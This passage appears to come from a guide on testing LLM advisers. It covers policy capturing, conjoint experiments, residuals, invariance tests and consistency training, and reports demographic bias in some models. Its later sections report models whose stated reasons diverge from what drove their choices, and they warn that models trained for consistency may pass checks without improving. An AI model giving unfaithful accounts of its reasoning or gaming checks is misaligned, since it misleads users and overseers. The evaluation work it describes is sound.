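An adviser who gives little weight to a client's answer may override her wishes. If she refuses all risk and means it, recommending 22% in stocks ignores her instructions, but if she ticked the wrong box, the same recommendation brings her closer to what she wants. The adviser cannot tell from a single answer which is the case.

The benchmark has this problem too. Suppose a client's facts predict an answer of 1.8, close to the survey average, but she answers 1, for no risk. The formula estimates her attitude at 1.8 − 0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 1.54, more than halfway to "average risks". An adviser that changes the stock allocation by 25 percentage points per level would then put about 13 points more of her money in stocks than if it had used her answer, even though she asked for no risk. Across many clients, such estimates may still be more accurate on average than the raw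 answers.

One way to limit the conflict is to consider a client's willingness to take risk separately from her capacity to bear it. Ross and Lo (2026) point out in *One Size Fits None* that suitability standards require financial advisers to assess both. Her savings and time horizon are evidence of her capacity, so they can justify recommending less risk than she wants, but it is much harder to see how they could justify recommending more.

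There is also a case for making advice follow a client's answers closely. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, collected recommendations from 32 models for 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models can generally give suitable advice, partly because it took account of important investor characteristics. This is compatible with answers being noisy, because the test compared different investors, and differences between people may be real even when one person's answers fluctuate. Bakshi and colleagues warn that tests based on invented clients give higher scores to models that respond to changes in answers, although the same sensitivity passes noise into the advice. They recommend that companies also test their advisers on pairs of answers from returning clients.

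### Testing against a written rule

The benchmark uses each model's own response to attitude as its standard, so it cannot show whether that response is the right size. A tester who wants an outside standard can write one, much as the builders of expert systems did. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) presents FinRiskEval, a benchmark of 1,720 profiles, and tests eight models against its own scoring rule for risk tolerance.

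The rule adds up points for 16 features, giving totals from −14 to 28, so it specifies how much the score should change when one answer changes. An income above $100,000 adds 2 points and an income below $50,000 subtracts 1, so moving a client from the lower band to the higher one should raise the score by exactly 3. Country and gender carry no points, so changing them should have no effect.

It also gives the client's stated attitude far less influence than the models in the other study did. A client who switches from a conservative strategy to market speculation gains 3 points on a 42-point scale, or 7% of the range. In the test with ratings from 0 to 10, going from 0 to 10 changed the recommended stock share by 48 to 72 percentage points. The comparison is rough because a risk score is not a portfolio, but it shows that two plausible views of a proportionate response can differ widely.

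The results of FinRiskEval are hard to interpret because the models received an incomplete version of the rule. For instance, the prompt listed 2, 1 or 0 points for age, but not which ages earn how many points. It also contradicted the paper on one feature, since the paper's rule lowers the score of clients who invest a large share of their income each month and the prompt instructed the models to raise it.

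Chawla and colleagues also compared the models' average scores with one "ideal" score for each of three risk bands, rather than with each profile's own score. GPT-4o's scores for low-risk profiles averaged 7.27 points above the ideal of −5. But that band runs from −14 to 5, so part of the gap may come from where the profiles' own scores fall within it.

The comparison between countries does not depend on the ideal scores. GPT-4o's average scores ranged from 10.94 for Chinese profiles to 11.96 for Indonesian ones. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no model scored consistently across regions and demographic groups. Without a baseline from repeated runs, however, a one-point gap could be due to chance. The models are also several generations old.

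### Financial facts and demographic cues

Agreeing on which facts should affect financial advice is easier than agreeing on how much each should change it. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), two researchers at Bond University in Australia divided nine client attributes into three groups. Risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income are financial and should affect the advice. Age, marital status and employment may reasonably affect it. Gender and ethnicity, which the prompts conveyed through names, should not affect it.

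The client attributes allow 17,496 combinations, from which the researchers drew 1,000 profiles. They gave each profile five times to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which chose a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. Between 83% and 92% of profiles got the same recommendation all five times, depending on the model. Risk tolerance and time horizon had by far the most influence on all three models. Older clients got more cautious portfolios than younger clients with the same time horizon.

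The paper found that Claude recommended somewhat bolder portfolios to women than to otherwise identical men, whereas *AI Financial Advice* found a small effect in the opposite direction for GPT-5.2. Gemini recommended slightly more cautious portfolios to non-White clients than to White clients. For one client near the boundary between two portfolios, the estimated chance of being recommended the boldest one was 37% if he was White and 27–28% if he was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers chose this client to make such differences easy to see, so the gap would be smaller for most people.

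The large number of answers makes this evidence look stronger than it is. The preprint of *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* used one answer per profile and found no significant effect of gender or ethnicity. The effects became significant only after the researchers added four more runs of the same 1,000 profiles. Since most profiles got the same recommendation every time, five answers about one client provide little more information than one, yet the tests within each model appear to count them as separate observations. Another 1,000 profiles would have provided better evidence than 4,000 repeats.

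Having only three portfolios to choose from could also hide small effects. If women were advised to hold half a percentage point less in stocks on average, as in *AI Financial Advice*, fewer than two in a hundred would move to the next portfolio down.

The models disagreed more about the financial facts than about the demographic cues. GPT 5.5 and Gemini chose more cautious portfolios for a client saving for a child's education than for one saving for retirement, while Claude chose riskier ones. All three agreed on only 73% of profiles. Deciding that a fact is relevant therefore does not settle whether it should make the advice more or less cautious.

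Advisers can also respond too little to a relevant fact. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a study of advice in 21 countries, finds that leading models fail to account for what a household owns and owes, even when the prompt states it. According to MIT Sloan, *AI Financial Advice* also found that chatbots adjusted poorly to shocks such as unemployment. A monotonicity check would miss an adviser that ignores a client's debts.

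## Can the adviser's unwritten rule be recovered from its recommendations?

Testers can try to reconstruct an LLM adviser's unwritten rule from its recommendations. They vary the facts of a case independently, collect the recommendations, and fit a simple formula that predicts the recommendations from the facts. Researchers who study human judgement call this policy capturing. The adviser behaves as if it weighted each fact by the formula's coefficients, although it may reach its answers in some other way.

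The facts given to the adviser must vary independently because they tend to go together in real cases. If experienced freelancers usually charge more, it is hard to tell from real applications whether an adviser rewards experience or high rates.

### Weights and interactions

The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

y = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε.

Here y is the recommendation expressed as a number, and each x is 1 if a fact is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant α is the prediction when every fact is absent, each β is the weight of one fact, and ε is the residual, which is y minus the prediction. Testers usually choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared residuals.

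Take the triage adviser that recommends the clinic for a head injury but staying home if the caller also takes a blood thinner. Let y be 1 for the clinic and 0 for home. Over all 16 cells, the best-fitting sum is

y = 0.25 + 0.5 × (head injury) − 0.5 × (blood thinner),

and fever and age have weights of zero.

| Head injury | Blood thinner | Actual y | Weighted sum | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
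| No | No | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| No | Yes | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

This sum explains two-thirds of the variance in the recommendations, but it wrongly implies that a blood thinner makes the advice milder for every caller. Testers can correct this by adding an interaction, a term γx₁x₂ that counts only when both facts are present. The best fit is then

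y = (head injury) − (head injury) × (blood thinner),

which matches every cell. The blood thinner's own weight is now zero, because in a formula with an interaction, that weight applies only to callers without a head injury.

Ten facts have 45 possible pairs, so testers often include only the interactions they have reason to expect. If they ran only a fraction of the combinations, they may also be unable to separate a fact's weight from the effect of an interaction, a problem called aliasing.

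### Choices between cases

Some advisers pick one case from several instead of scoring each one. For these advisers, testers can use a form of policy capturing called a conjoint experiment. They describe two or more cases with randomly chosen facts, ask the adviser to pick one, and repeat this many times.

Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as US immigration officers and choose between 10,000 pairs of fictional applicants. They gave each applicant j a weighted sum of facts, uⱼ, and fitted the weights to the formula

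P(choose j) = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)).

GPT-4's weight for being male was −0.52. If a man and a woman are otherwise identical, the formula gives the man a chance of 1/(1 + e^0.52), or about 37%.

Many conjoint studies instead report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this as the change in the probability of choosing a case when one fact changes, averaged over the other facts. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains that researchers use an average because there are too many combinations to estimate the effect in each one. They can look for interactions by calculating the same average within a subgroup of cases.

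The average effect depends on which cases the testers include, so it can be tiny even for a dangerous fault. For the faulty triage adviser, a blood thinner lowers the clinic rate by 50 percentage points if half of the callers have a head injury, but by only one point if one caller in a hundred does.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Fable 5. In each trial, a model chose among five hotels that differed in price, guest rating, reviews and other facts. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. A high rating also counted for more when it came from many reviews, an interaction that most travellers would probably accept.

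Being listed first also added about 2.9 points on average, and about 26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Baig and colleagues convert such effects into money. A $120 price increase leads to a drop of 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar, so the average effect of being first is worth about $12 a night. This conversion assumes that every dollar matters equally, but the first $60 of the increase led to a drop of 21.4 points and the second $60 to a drop of only 8.7. Being first would be worth about $8 a night at the first rate and $20 at the second.

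### A hiring experiment

The largest example of policy capturing here comes from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 10,800 fictional software developer profiles with each of 16 project briefs, for 172,800 pairs. The team had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Malt was using, rate the chance of hiring in each pair from 0 to 10 three times, and averaged the scores.

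The profiles varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, past employers, education and first name. The team describes the design as a full factorial, but the levels it lists would give 21,600 profiles, twice the stated number. One of the facts may therefore not have varied independently.

A weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in the scores. The table shows some of the weights, measured relative to a reference candidate who fits the brief in every respect and is a European man with a master's degree.

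| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on-site | −0.5 |
| Skills close to those required | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 |

The two effects of names are too small to distinguish from zero. But when Hoffmann and colleagues added interactions, some weights differed between groups. Among candidates who fitted the brief perfectly, men with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than men with European names. The penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for men with Arabic names, so they scored 0.045 points higher among inexperienced candidates. Their penalty for having no record on the platform was 0.068 points larger, so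 they scored 0.094 points lower among newcomers. Such opposing differences can cancel out in the average.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. That conclusion seems too strong for these figures, since 0.071 points is only about 3% of the penalty for inexperience. With so many pairs, an experiment can detect differences too small to affect most decisions.

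Names and education could matter more when candidates are nearly equal. In a preliminary test, the model ranked three candidates at a time, and names and education carried more weight than in the individual scores. Skills became by far the most influential factor, while experience and reputation lost influence. In another test, on writers of web content, women's names lowered the average score. A fitted rule therefore describes how a model handles one task in one format, and testers should not assume that it holds for other tasks or formats.

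A rule recovered from one model may not hold for the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash is now several generations old, so the weights fitted to it mainly illustrate the method. *JudgeProfile* (2026), which fits weights to models that grade other models' answers, shows how far related models can differ. Gemma 3 gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, while the larger Gemma 4 gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness.

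### What 90% leaves unexplained

A formula that explains 90% of the variance sounds almost complete. But the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the unexplained part has a standard deviation of

1.3 × √0.10 ≈ 0.41 points.

That is more than the penalty for having related skills instead of the required ones.

Suppose a client interviews everyone who scores at least 7, and the fitted rule predicts 7.2 for one candidate. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the model's actual score has a 31% chance of being below 7. For a candidate with a predicted score of 8, the chance is under 1%. If the predicted scores also follow a bell curve and the client instead sets the cut-off at the average score of 6.5, the predicted and actual scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for roughly 10% of all candidates.

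Run-to-run variation accounts for less than 2% of the unexplained variance, because scores differed across the three runs for only 2.48% of pairs, and never by more than one point. Rounding might account for about half. If the model's scores were a smooth weighted sum rounded to whole points, rounding alone would give residuals with a standard deviation of 0.29.

The remainder presumably comes from interactions. A random forest, which can represent them, explained 93% of the variance, leaving a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Hoffmann and colleagues take the small improvement as a sign that the language model mostly adds up separate facts. They fitted the forest and measured the 93% on the same data, so the real improvement may be even smaller.

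### Residuals as a guide to retesting

Testers can use the residuals to decide which cells to examine next. Suppose another triage adviser rates urgency from 0 to 10 in the same 16 cells. Its ratings are an exact weighted sum in 15 of them, but 4 points too low for callers aged 75 or under with a head injury, a blood thinner and no fever. When the testers fit a weighted sum to all 16 cells, the faulty cell slightly distorts the weights, but its residual is −2.75, and no other residual is larger than 0.75 in either direction.

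A fault that affects many cells is harder to find this way. In the earlier table, the adviser with the blood-thinner fault has residuals of the same size in every cell, including those where its advice is sound, so no single cell looks suspicious. But the residuals are negative when head injury and blood thinner are both present or both absent, and positive otherwise, so the testers know to add the interaction between those two inputs.

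Large tests also produce large residuals by chance. If the residuals follow a bell curve, about 470 of 172,800 pairs would be more than three standard deviations from the prediction. Testers should therefore collect fresh answers for the worst cells and look for levels those cells share.

Even a persistent residual may only mean that the formula omits a relevant fact. *Autorubric* (2026) fitted weights to the marks that people had given students' answers. The weights explained more than 98% of the variance for three of the four questions, but only 54% for the other. One reason was that 13 students had received full marks overall, although the records listed every criterion as unmet. The formula could not account for these marks because it had no term for an answer that was correct overall, not because the marks were erratic.

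The missing fact can also be one the testers thought was neutral. Baig and colleagues gave their hotels 40 invented names, such as "Hotel Arden", chosen to suggest nothing about quality. The names still had a small but statistically significant effect on the choices.

### A good fit can hide reversals

In the hiring experiment, the formula gave each daily rate its own weight. The model scored the client's target of €400 highest and took off 0.3 to 0.6 points for rates above or below it. A developer below the target could therefore improve their score by charging more. The formula can fit this pattern as easily as a steady decline, so a high percentage of explained variance is not evidence of monotonicity.

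Even when the weights run in the expected order, the adviser may score some individual pairs in the opposite order. Exact skills are worth 0.3 points more than related skills on average. If the residuals of two otherwise identical profiles were independent, their difference would have a standard deviation of 0.58 points, and the candidate with the better skills would score lower in about 30% of pairs. Similar profiles probably have similar residuals, so the true figure is likely to be lower. Testers with a full factorial can measure it directly by comparing the matched pairs.

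The same limitation applies to the hotel experiment. Before converting effects to dollars, Baig and colleagues confirmed that a higher price lowered the average chance of a recommendation. A model could pass this check even if it sometimes chose a hotel only after its price went up.

### Can the adviser state its own rule?

Asking the adviser what mattered would take much less work than running thousands of cases. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested how well this works on small models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with more and less reasoning.

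The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two software systems. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep to the treatment. Neither option was better on all four attributes. After choosing, the model had to name the most important attribute.

Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices in 400 problems and tested it on another 100. They calculated each attribute's contribution to a choice by multiplying its weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. They treated the attribute with the largest contribution towards the predicted choice as the one that drove the decision. For example, if safety has a weight of 1 and efficacy a weight of 0.8, and the chosen drug is one level better on safety and two levels better on efficacy, the contributions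 are 1 and 1.6. Efficacy therefore drove the choice, even though safety has the greater weight.

The fitted rules predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The attribute that the model named matched the one inferred to drive its choices in only 61.0% of cases. When Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it less than 1% of the time, so they were not naming attributes at random.

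Some mismatches are close calls. If safety contributes 1.0 and efficacy 0.95, naming efficacy is hardly a mistake. In the quarter of cases where the top two contributions were closest, the stated and inferred attributes disagreed 42% of the time. Where the gap was widest, they still disagreed 11% of the time.

To check whether the stated or the inferred driver was closer to the truth, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the two disagreed, from three combinations of model and topic, and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, compared with 36.0% for the stated one. Some choices would have changed anyway, since across the main tests two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when the order, the labels or only the run differed. This variation affects both figures, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

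The hotel study found a similar mixture of accurate and misleading reasons. For each model, Baig and colleagues ranked the facts by how often the model mentioned them in its stated reasons and by how strongly they affected its choices. The two rankings correlated at 0.59 to 0.85. But at most 0.7% of the stated reasons mentioned a hotel's place in the list, and one model mentioned the brand in up to 55% of its reasons although brand had little effect overall. Likewise, in Mao and Zhao's interviews, GPT-3.5 wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet its choices favoured women.

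A model may give a plausible reason because it knows what people usually care about. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) ruled this out by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people with randomly weighted preferences, such as a strong liking for low ceilings. The training examples contained choices but never the weights. The weights the models reported correlated with those inferred from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After further training on examples of correct reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75. The best result the paper cites for people is about 0.80.

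Recent models still have trouble reporting what influenced their answers without special training. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested whether eleven frontier models could report whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on suggestions that had an influence and on those that didn't, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Training raised the figure for one small model from 0.49 to 0.86. An adviser's stated reasons can therefore suggest which facts to vary, but testers have to vary those facts to find out whether they affect the recommendation.

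### Error, exception or wrong formula?

When a recommendation departs from the fitted rule, the adviser may have made a mistake, made a sensible exception, or followed a consistent rule that the formula cannot express. The residual alone is not enough to tell which.

Mao and Zhao's experiment contains a possible example. According to GPT-3.5's answer in an interview, many earlier tourist trips to the US might cast doubt on a claim of persecution, because the applicant could have asked for asylum on one of those trips. Such trips would then count against people seeking asylum but in favour of other applicants. Mao and Zhao fitted only a separate weight for each fact, so a choice based on this reasoning would have looked like a departure from the rule.

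Testers can first try another type of formula. A weighted sum suits an adviser that trades strengths against weaknesses, while a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, suits one that makes exceptions. A tree can express the blood-thinner fault with two questions, one about a head injury and then one about a blood thinner.

Decision trees need many branches when a recommendation depends on many small facts added together. Suppose an adviser recommends the clinic to anyone with at least three of five symptoms. A weighted sum with equal weights and a cut-off describes this rule in one line, but a tree needs 20 branches. If both types of formula fail to explain the same cell, the choice of formula is less likely to be the cause.

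A more flexible formula can also hide errors by fitting them. A tree with one branch for every cell reproduces all the recommendations, right or wrong, and leaves no residuals. Testers should therefore judge each formula on cells they did not use to fit it. Freedman and Toni compared their weighted sum with a formula that could treat each combination of differences separately. On new problems, the weighted sum was 80.4% accurate and the more flexible formula was 80.6% accurate. Strong and common interactions would probably have produced a bigger improvement, though 400 problems are too few to rule out rare ones.

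A rule isn't acceptable just because it predicts the adviser's recommendations better, so experts have to judge the cases where the two still disagree. They could see both recommendations for each case without knowing which is the adviser's and which is the fitted rule's. If they prefer the adviser's, it has probably made a sensible exception; otherwise, it has probably made an error. Experts should also review the rule itself, because a mistake the adviser makes in every case becomes part of the rule and produces no disagreement. Testers can find some contradictions without a fitted rule by comparing decisions directly, as in a fortiori reasoning.

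Hoffmann and colleagues propose a larger version of expert review, in which recruiters rate the same fictional profiles and the team fits the same formula to their ratings. The recruiters would know that the profiles are invented, but also that their ratings will determine which real freelancers the platform recommends to them, which gives them a reason to answer honestly. The comparison would show where the model's weights differ from the recruiters', but recruiters can be biased too, so a match would not mean the weights are fair.

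The penalty for low daily rates shows why such a review is necessary. In one case, Gemini's explanation was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". But each profile already stated the freelancer's years of experience, and the formula had already deducted points for having too few. A recruiter would have to decide whether an unusually low rate is a separate warning sign or whether the model is penalising inexperience twice.

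## What does a failed or a passed test show?

Suppose the triage service tests 100 pairs of vignettes under a hard relation, such as the rule that worse breathlessness never calls for milder advice, and 12 pairs fail. Each failed pair contains at least one wrong recommendation, though the testers cannot tell which. If no vignette appears in more than one pair, the testers have not counted any error twice, so at least 12 of the 200 recommendations (6%) are wrong.

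If a share v of non-overlapping comparisons fails and each comparison involves k answers, at least v/k of the answers are wrong. The failure rate sets no useful upper limit on the share of wrong answers, because both answers in a pair can be wrong whether the pair passes or fails. A test with 12 failed pairs could therefore contain 200 wrong answers.

The bound is weaker when pairs share an answer. If testers compare one mildly ill caller with 100 sicker ones and 12 pairs fail, one overcautious answer to the mildly ill caller could have caused all 12 failures. Testers should then count only failed pairs that share no answers, which leaves one in this example.

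The 6% also applies only to the answers collected. If the 100 pairs are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate is about 7% to 20%. The testers can then claim that at least 3.5% of the adviser's recommendations on such cases are wrong, which is half the lower limit.

### When the bound does not hold

An adviser can violate a soft relation without giving a wrong answer. In the sample that Cho and colleagues read, 62% of the failures were genuine. At that rate, about 7 of the 12 failures would be genuine, and the bound would fall to 7 wrong answers in 200. The testers would have to read the cases to know the actual number.

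An adviser can also violate a hard relation without giving a wrong recommendation, if both recommendations are acceptable for both callers. The violation then shows only that the adviser did not apply the same standard to both callers.

When an adviser's answers vary by chance, the bound applies to the answers it gave in the test, not to its usual recommendations. If an adviser chooses the right one of two options 94% of the time in every case, about 11% of its pairs in an invariance test will differ (2 × 0.94 × 0.06). Each of those pairs contains a wrong answer, but the adviser's most frequent recommendation is right in all 200 cases. Before testers apply the bound to an adviser's usual recommendations, they need to run each case many times and compare the most frequent answers.

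### Why a sound adviser can appear to fail

An added fact may imply something that the vignette does not state. Testers might add "her neighbour drove her to the pharmacy this morning" and expect the recommendation to stay the same, but the sentence could suggest that Emma feels too ill to drive, or that she has tried a medicine without success. People also infer details they aren't given. Vardi and Sedoc give the example of someone who is asked whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students and thinks of an engineering student they know.

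The options may also be nearly equal. Vardi and Sedoc argue that a model can then reasonably change its recommendation from run to run, and that this variation is useful because it shows the user that the model has no strong preference. This defence applies only to random variation. If Emma usually gets one option and Lucy the other, the recommendation depends on the name, even if the options are nearly equal.

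Sometimes a test fails because the relation itself is wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models a table of results from a gene experiment and asked for the top 20 genes, using two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. ChatGPT's two lists had about 17 genes in common, but Gemini's had only about three. Riasat acknowledges, however, that one prompt emphasised statistical significance and the other the size of the effect, so Gemini may have been following two different instructions.

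Testers can distinguish these explanations in four steps:

1. **Repeat both versions.** If the gap disappears, the cause was chance. If the adviser splits almost evenly on both versions, it probably has no clear preference.
2. **Isolate the fact.** The testers could add that the neighbour drove because Emma's car was being repaired. If the original advice returns, the adviser had probably treated the lift as a sign of illness.
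3. **Ask experts who have not seen the adviser's answers.** They should list every acceptable recommendation for each version, so that the testers can tell an error from a choice between acceptable options.
4. **Revise the relation without regard to the result.** Vardi and Sedoc insist that whether a variation is reasonable must not depend on whether the recommendation survives it. Testers should therefore apply a new exclusion rule to passed pairs as well, and try the revised relation on new cases.

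Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs contain a flawed alteration, and 8 of those failed while 12 passed. Removing only the 8 failures leaves 4 violations in 92 pairs, or 4.3%. This rate is too low because the 92 pairs still include the 12 flawed pairs that passed, and those passes are not evidence either way. Removing all 20 flawed pairs leaves 4 violations in 80 pairs, or 5%.

### Advisers that pass too easily

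An adviser that tells every caller to see a doctor passes every invariance and monotonicity test. To detect this failure, testers need pairs of cases that require different advice, such as a caller with a mild cough and the same caller struggling to breathe at rest.

The table compares four imaginary advisers. In half the pairs in the last column, the right advice changes from home to clinic, and in the other half it changes from clinic to emergency. The random adviser chooses each of the three recommendations equally often.

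| Adviser | Passes invariance | Passes monotonicity | Becomes more urgent when it should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "see a clinic" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One step too mild, where possible | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Random | 33% | 67% | 33% |

The third adviser sends patients who need emergency care to the clinic and tells patients who need the clinic to stay home. It responds correctly to half of the required changes, so testers who checked only the pairs that should end in emergency care would find no fault. Testing it on one emergency with an undisputed answer would reveal the error.

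### Stable answers that are wrong

Riasat's study shows that repetition alone can establish little. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table listing each gene's adjusted significance value, and asked for either the genes that met a given cut-off or the top 20 borderline genes. Riasat then compared the models' answers with reference answers from a standard statistical procedure.

She measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no genes in common. The models' answers hardly varied over ten runs of each task, and all three scored 1.00 for agreement with themselves on the borderline genes. Their agreement with the reference was very different.

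| Task | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genes that meet the strict cut-off | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes that meet only the relaxed cut-off | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.14 means that about 5 of the 20 genes ChatGPT listed were right, and it gave the same list every time. In another task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Claude's scores of 0 are harder to interpret, because an empty list and a list of wrong genes both score 0, and an adviser that always returned an empty list would also be perfectly stable. The study used one dataset and one reference procedure, so its figures do not show how often stable advice is wrong elsewhere.

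*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such mistakes as self-consistent errors, in which the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further random samples all have the same meaning. This test cannot show that a model always gives the same answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will still match it in about 46% of tests (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46).

### Does coherence go with accuracy?

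A forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another might also be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. They used one set of questions from forecasting websites and another from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

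For each of their ten checks, they calculated the correlation between forecasters' inconsistency and their Brier scores. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The second column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass, which follows from the arithmetic of each check.

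| What the forecasts must satisfy | Always 50% | Website questions | News questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | passes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewordings get the same forecast | passes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | passes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | passes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | passes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
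| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | passes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of its chances with and without B | passes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | fails | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | fails | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | fails | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All checks combined | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The constant forecaster fails the two checks with the strongest correlations on each set. It passes seven others, and only one of those has a correlation above 0.3 on both sets. This suggests that a check is most informative about accuracy when a forecaster with no knowledge cannot pass it, though ten checks are too few to establish a pattern.

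The correlations are uncertain because Paleka and colleagues tested only eight models, with and without written reasoning, and left out forecasters that did worse than guessing. With a dozen forecasters, for example, an observed correlation of 0.62 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.88. The paper also acknowledges that better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the combined figures for consistency.

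Even if more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, it does not follow that making one of them more consistent will improve its forecasts. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other, accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained on consistency might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

### Training a model to be consistent

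Developers can also reward consistency during training. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a small Llama model on questions about jobs and investments, each in a version for men and a version for women. They used reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward depended on the entropy of each answer,

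H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the text made up of the symbol v. The model earned more for answers with high entropy, which the paper treats as a sign of rich information, and for a small difference in entropy between the two versions.

This reward does not depend on what the advice recommends. "Sell the shares and keep the bonds" and "sell the bonds and keep the shares" contain exactly the same words, so their entropy is equal. A model that gave the first answer to men and the second to women would receive the full reward for consistency.

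Training brought the average entropies closer together. For jobs, they were 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training and 4.56 for both afterwards. For investments, the gap fell from 0.21 to 0.03. However, neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so part of the improvement may be chance.

The results for individual questions add to this doubt. Of the 51 questions, 3 had a gap that was significant at the 5% level before training, and 2 did after training. Chance alone would produce 2 or 3. Prabhune and colleagues did not measure whether the advice became better or worse. They acknowledge that entropy may not capture what users mean by consistency, and that larger models may behave differently.

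A more direct method rewards the answer itself. The model attempts each problem several times, and training rewards the most common answer. Hwang and Hwang (2026) explain in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that this drives the model towards its initial majority answer, right or wrong, and can eliminate the correct answer from its attempts. Developers can add a reward for varied answers to prevent this. But Hwang and Hwang prove for a simplified model that a variety reward that treats all answers alike cannot change a wrong majority answer to the correct one.

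This kind of training can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model chooses between two answers in each of ten cases, and picks the right one 60% of the time in eight cases and 40% of the time in the other two. Its average accuracy is 56%. If training makes it always give whichever answer it used to give more often, accuracy rises to 80%, but it now gets the other two cases wrong every time. Before training, testers who asked about either of those cases twice would have got different answers 48% of the time, a sign that something was wrong. Repeating the question after training can't reveal the error, because the answer never changes.

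Experiments on mathematics problems show that a model can become more consistent without becoming correspondingly more accurate. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's agreement with itself rose faster when it trained on its own majority answers than when it trained on correct answers, but its accuracy did not rise to match. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that when such training continued for longer, accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model became a constant adviser, writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

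### Grading a single recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc call their scheme for grading recommendations the reliance certificate. It has four tiers of tests, and the earliest tier with a reversal determines the grade.

| Tier | Laptop or tablet for college students? | Tests | Grade after a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | The same question again | 10 | No Warrant |
| Equivalent wording | Options swapped, "better" changed to "worse", a close synonym | about 4 | No Warrant |
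| Narrower contexts | Engineering students | 8 | Conditional Warrant |
| Wider or related contexts | All students, high-school students | 8 | Basic Warrant |

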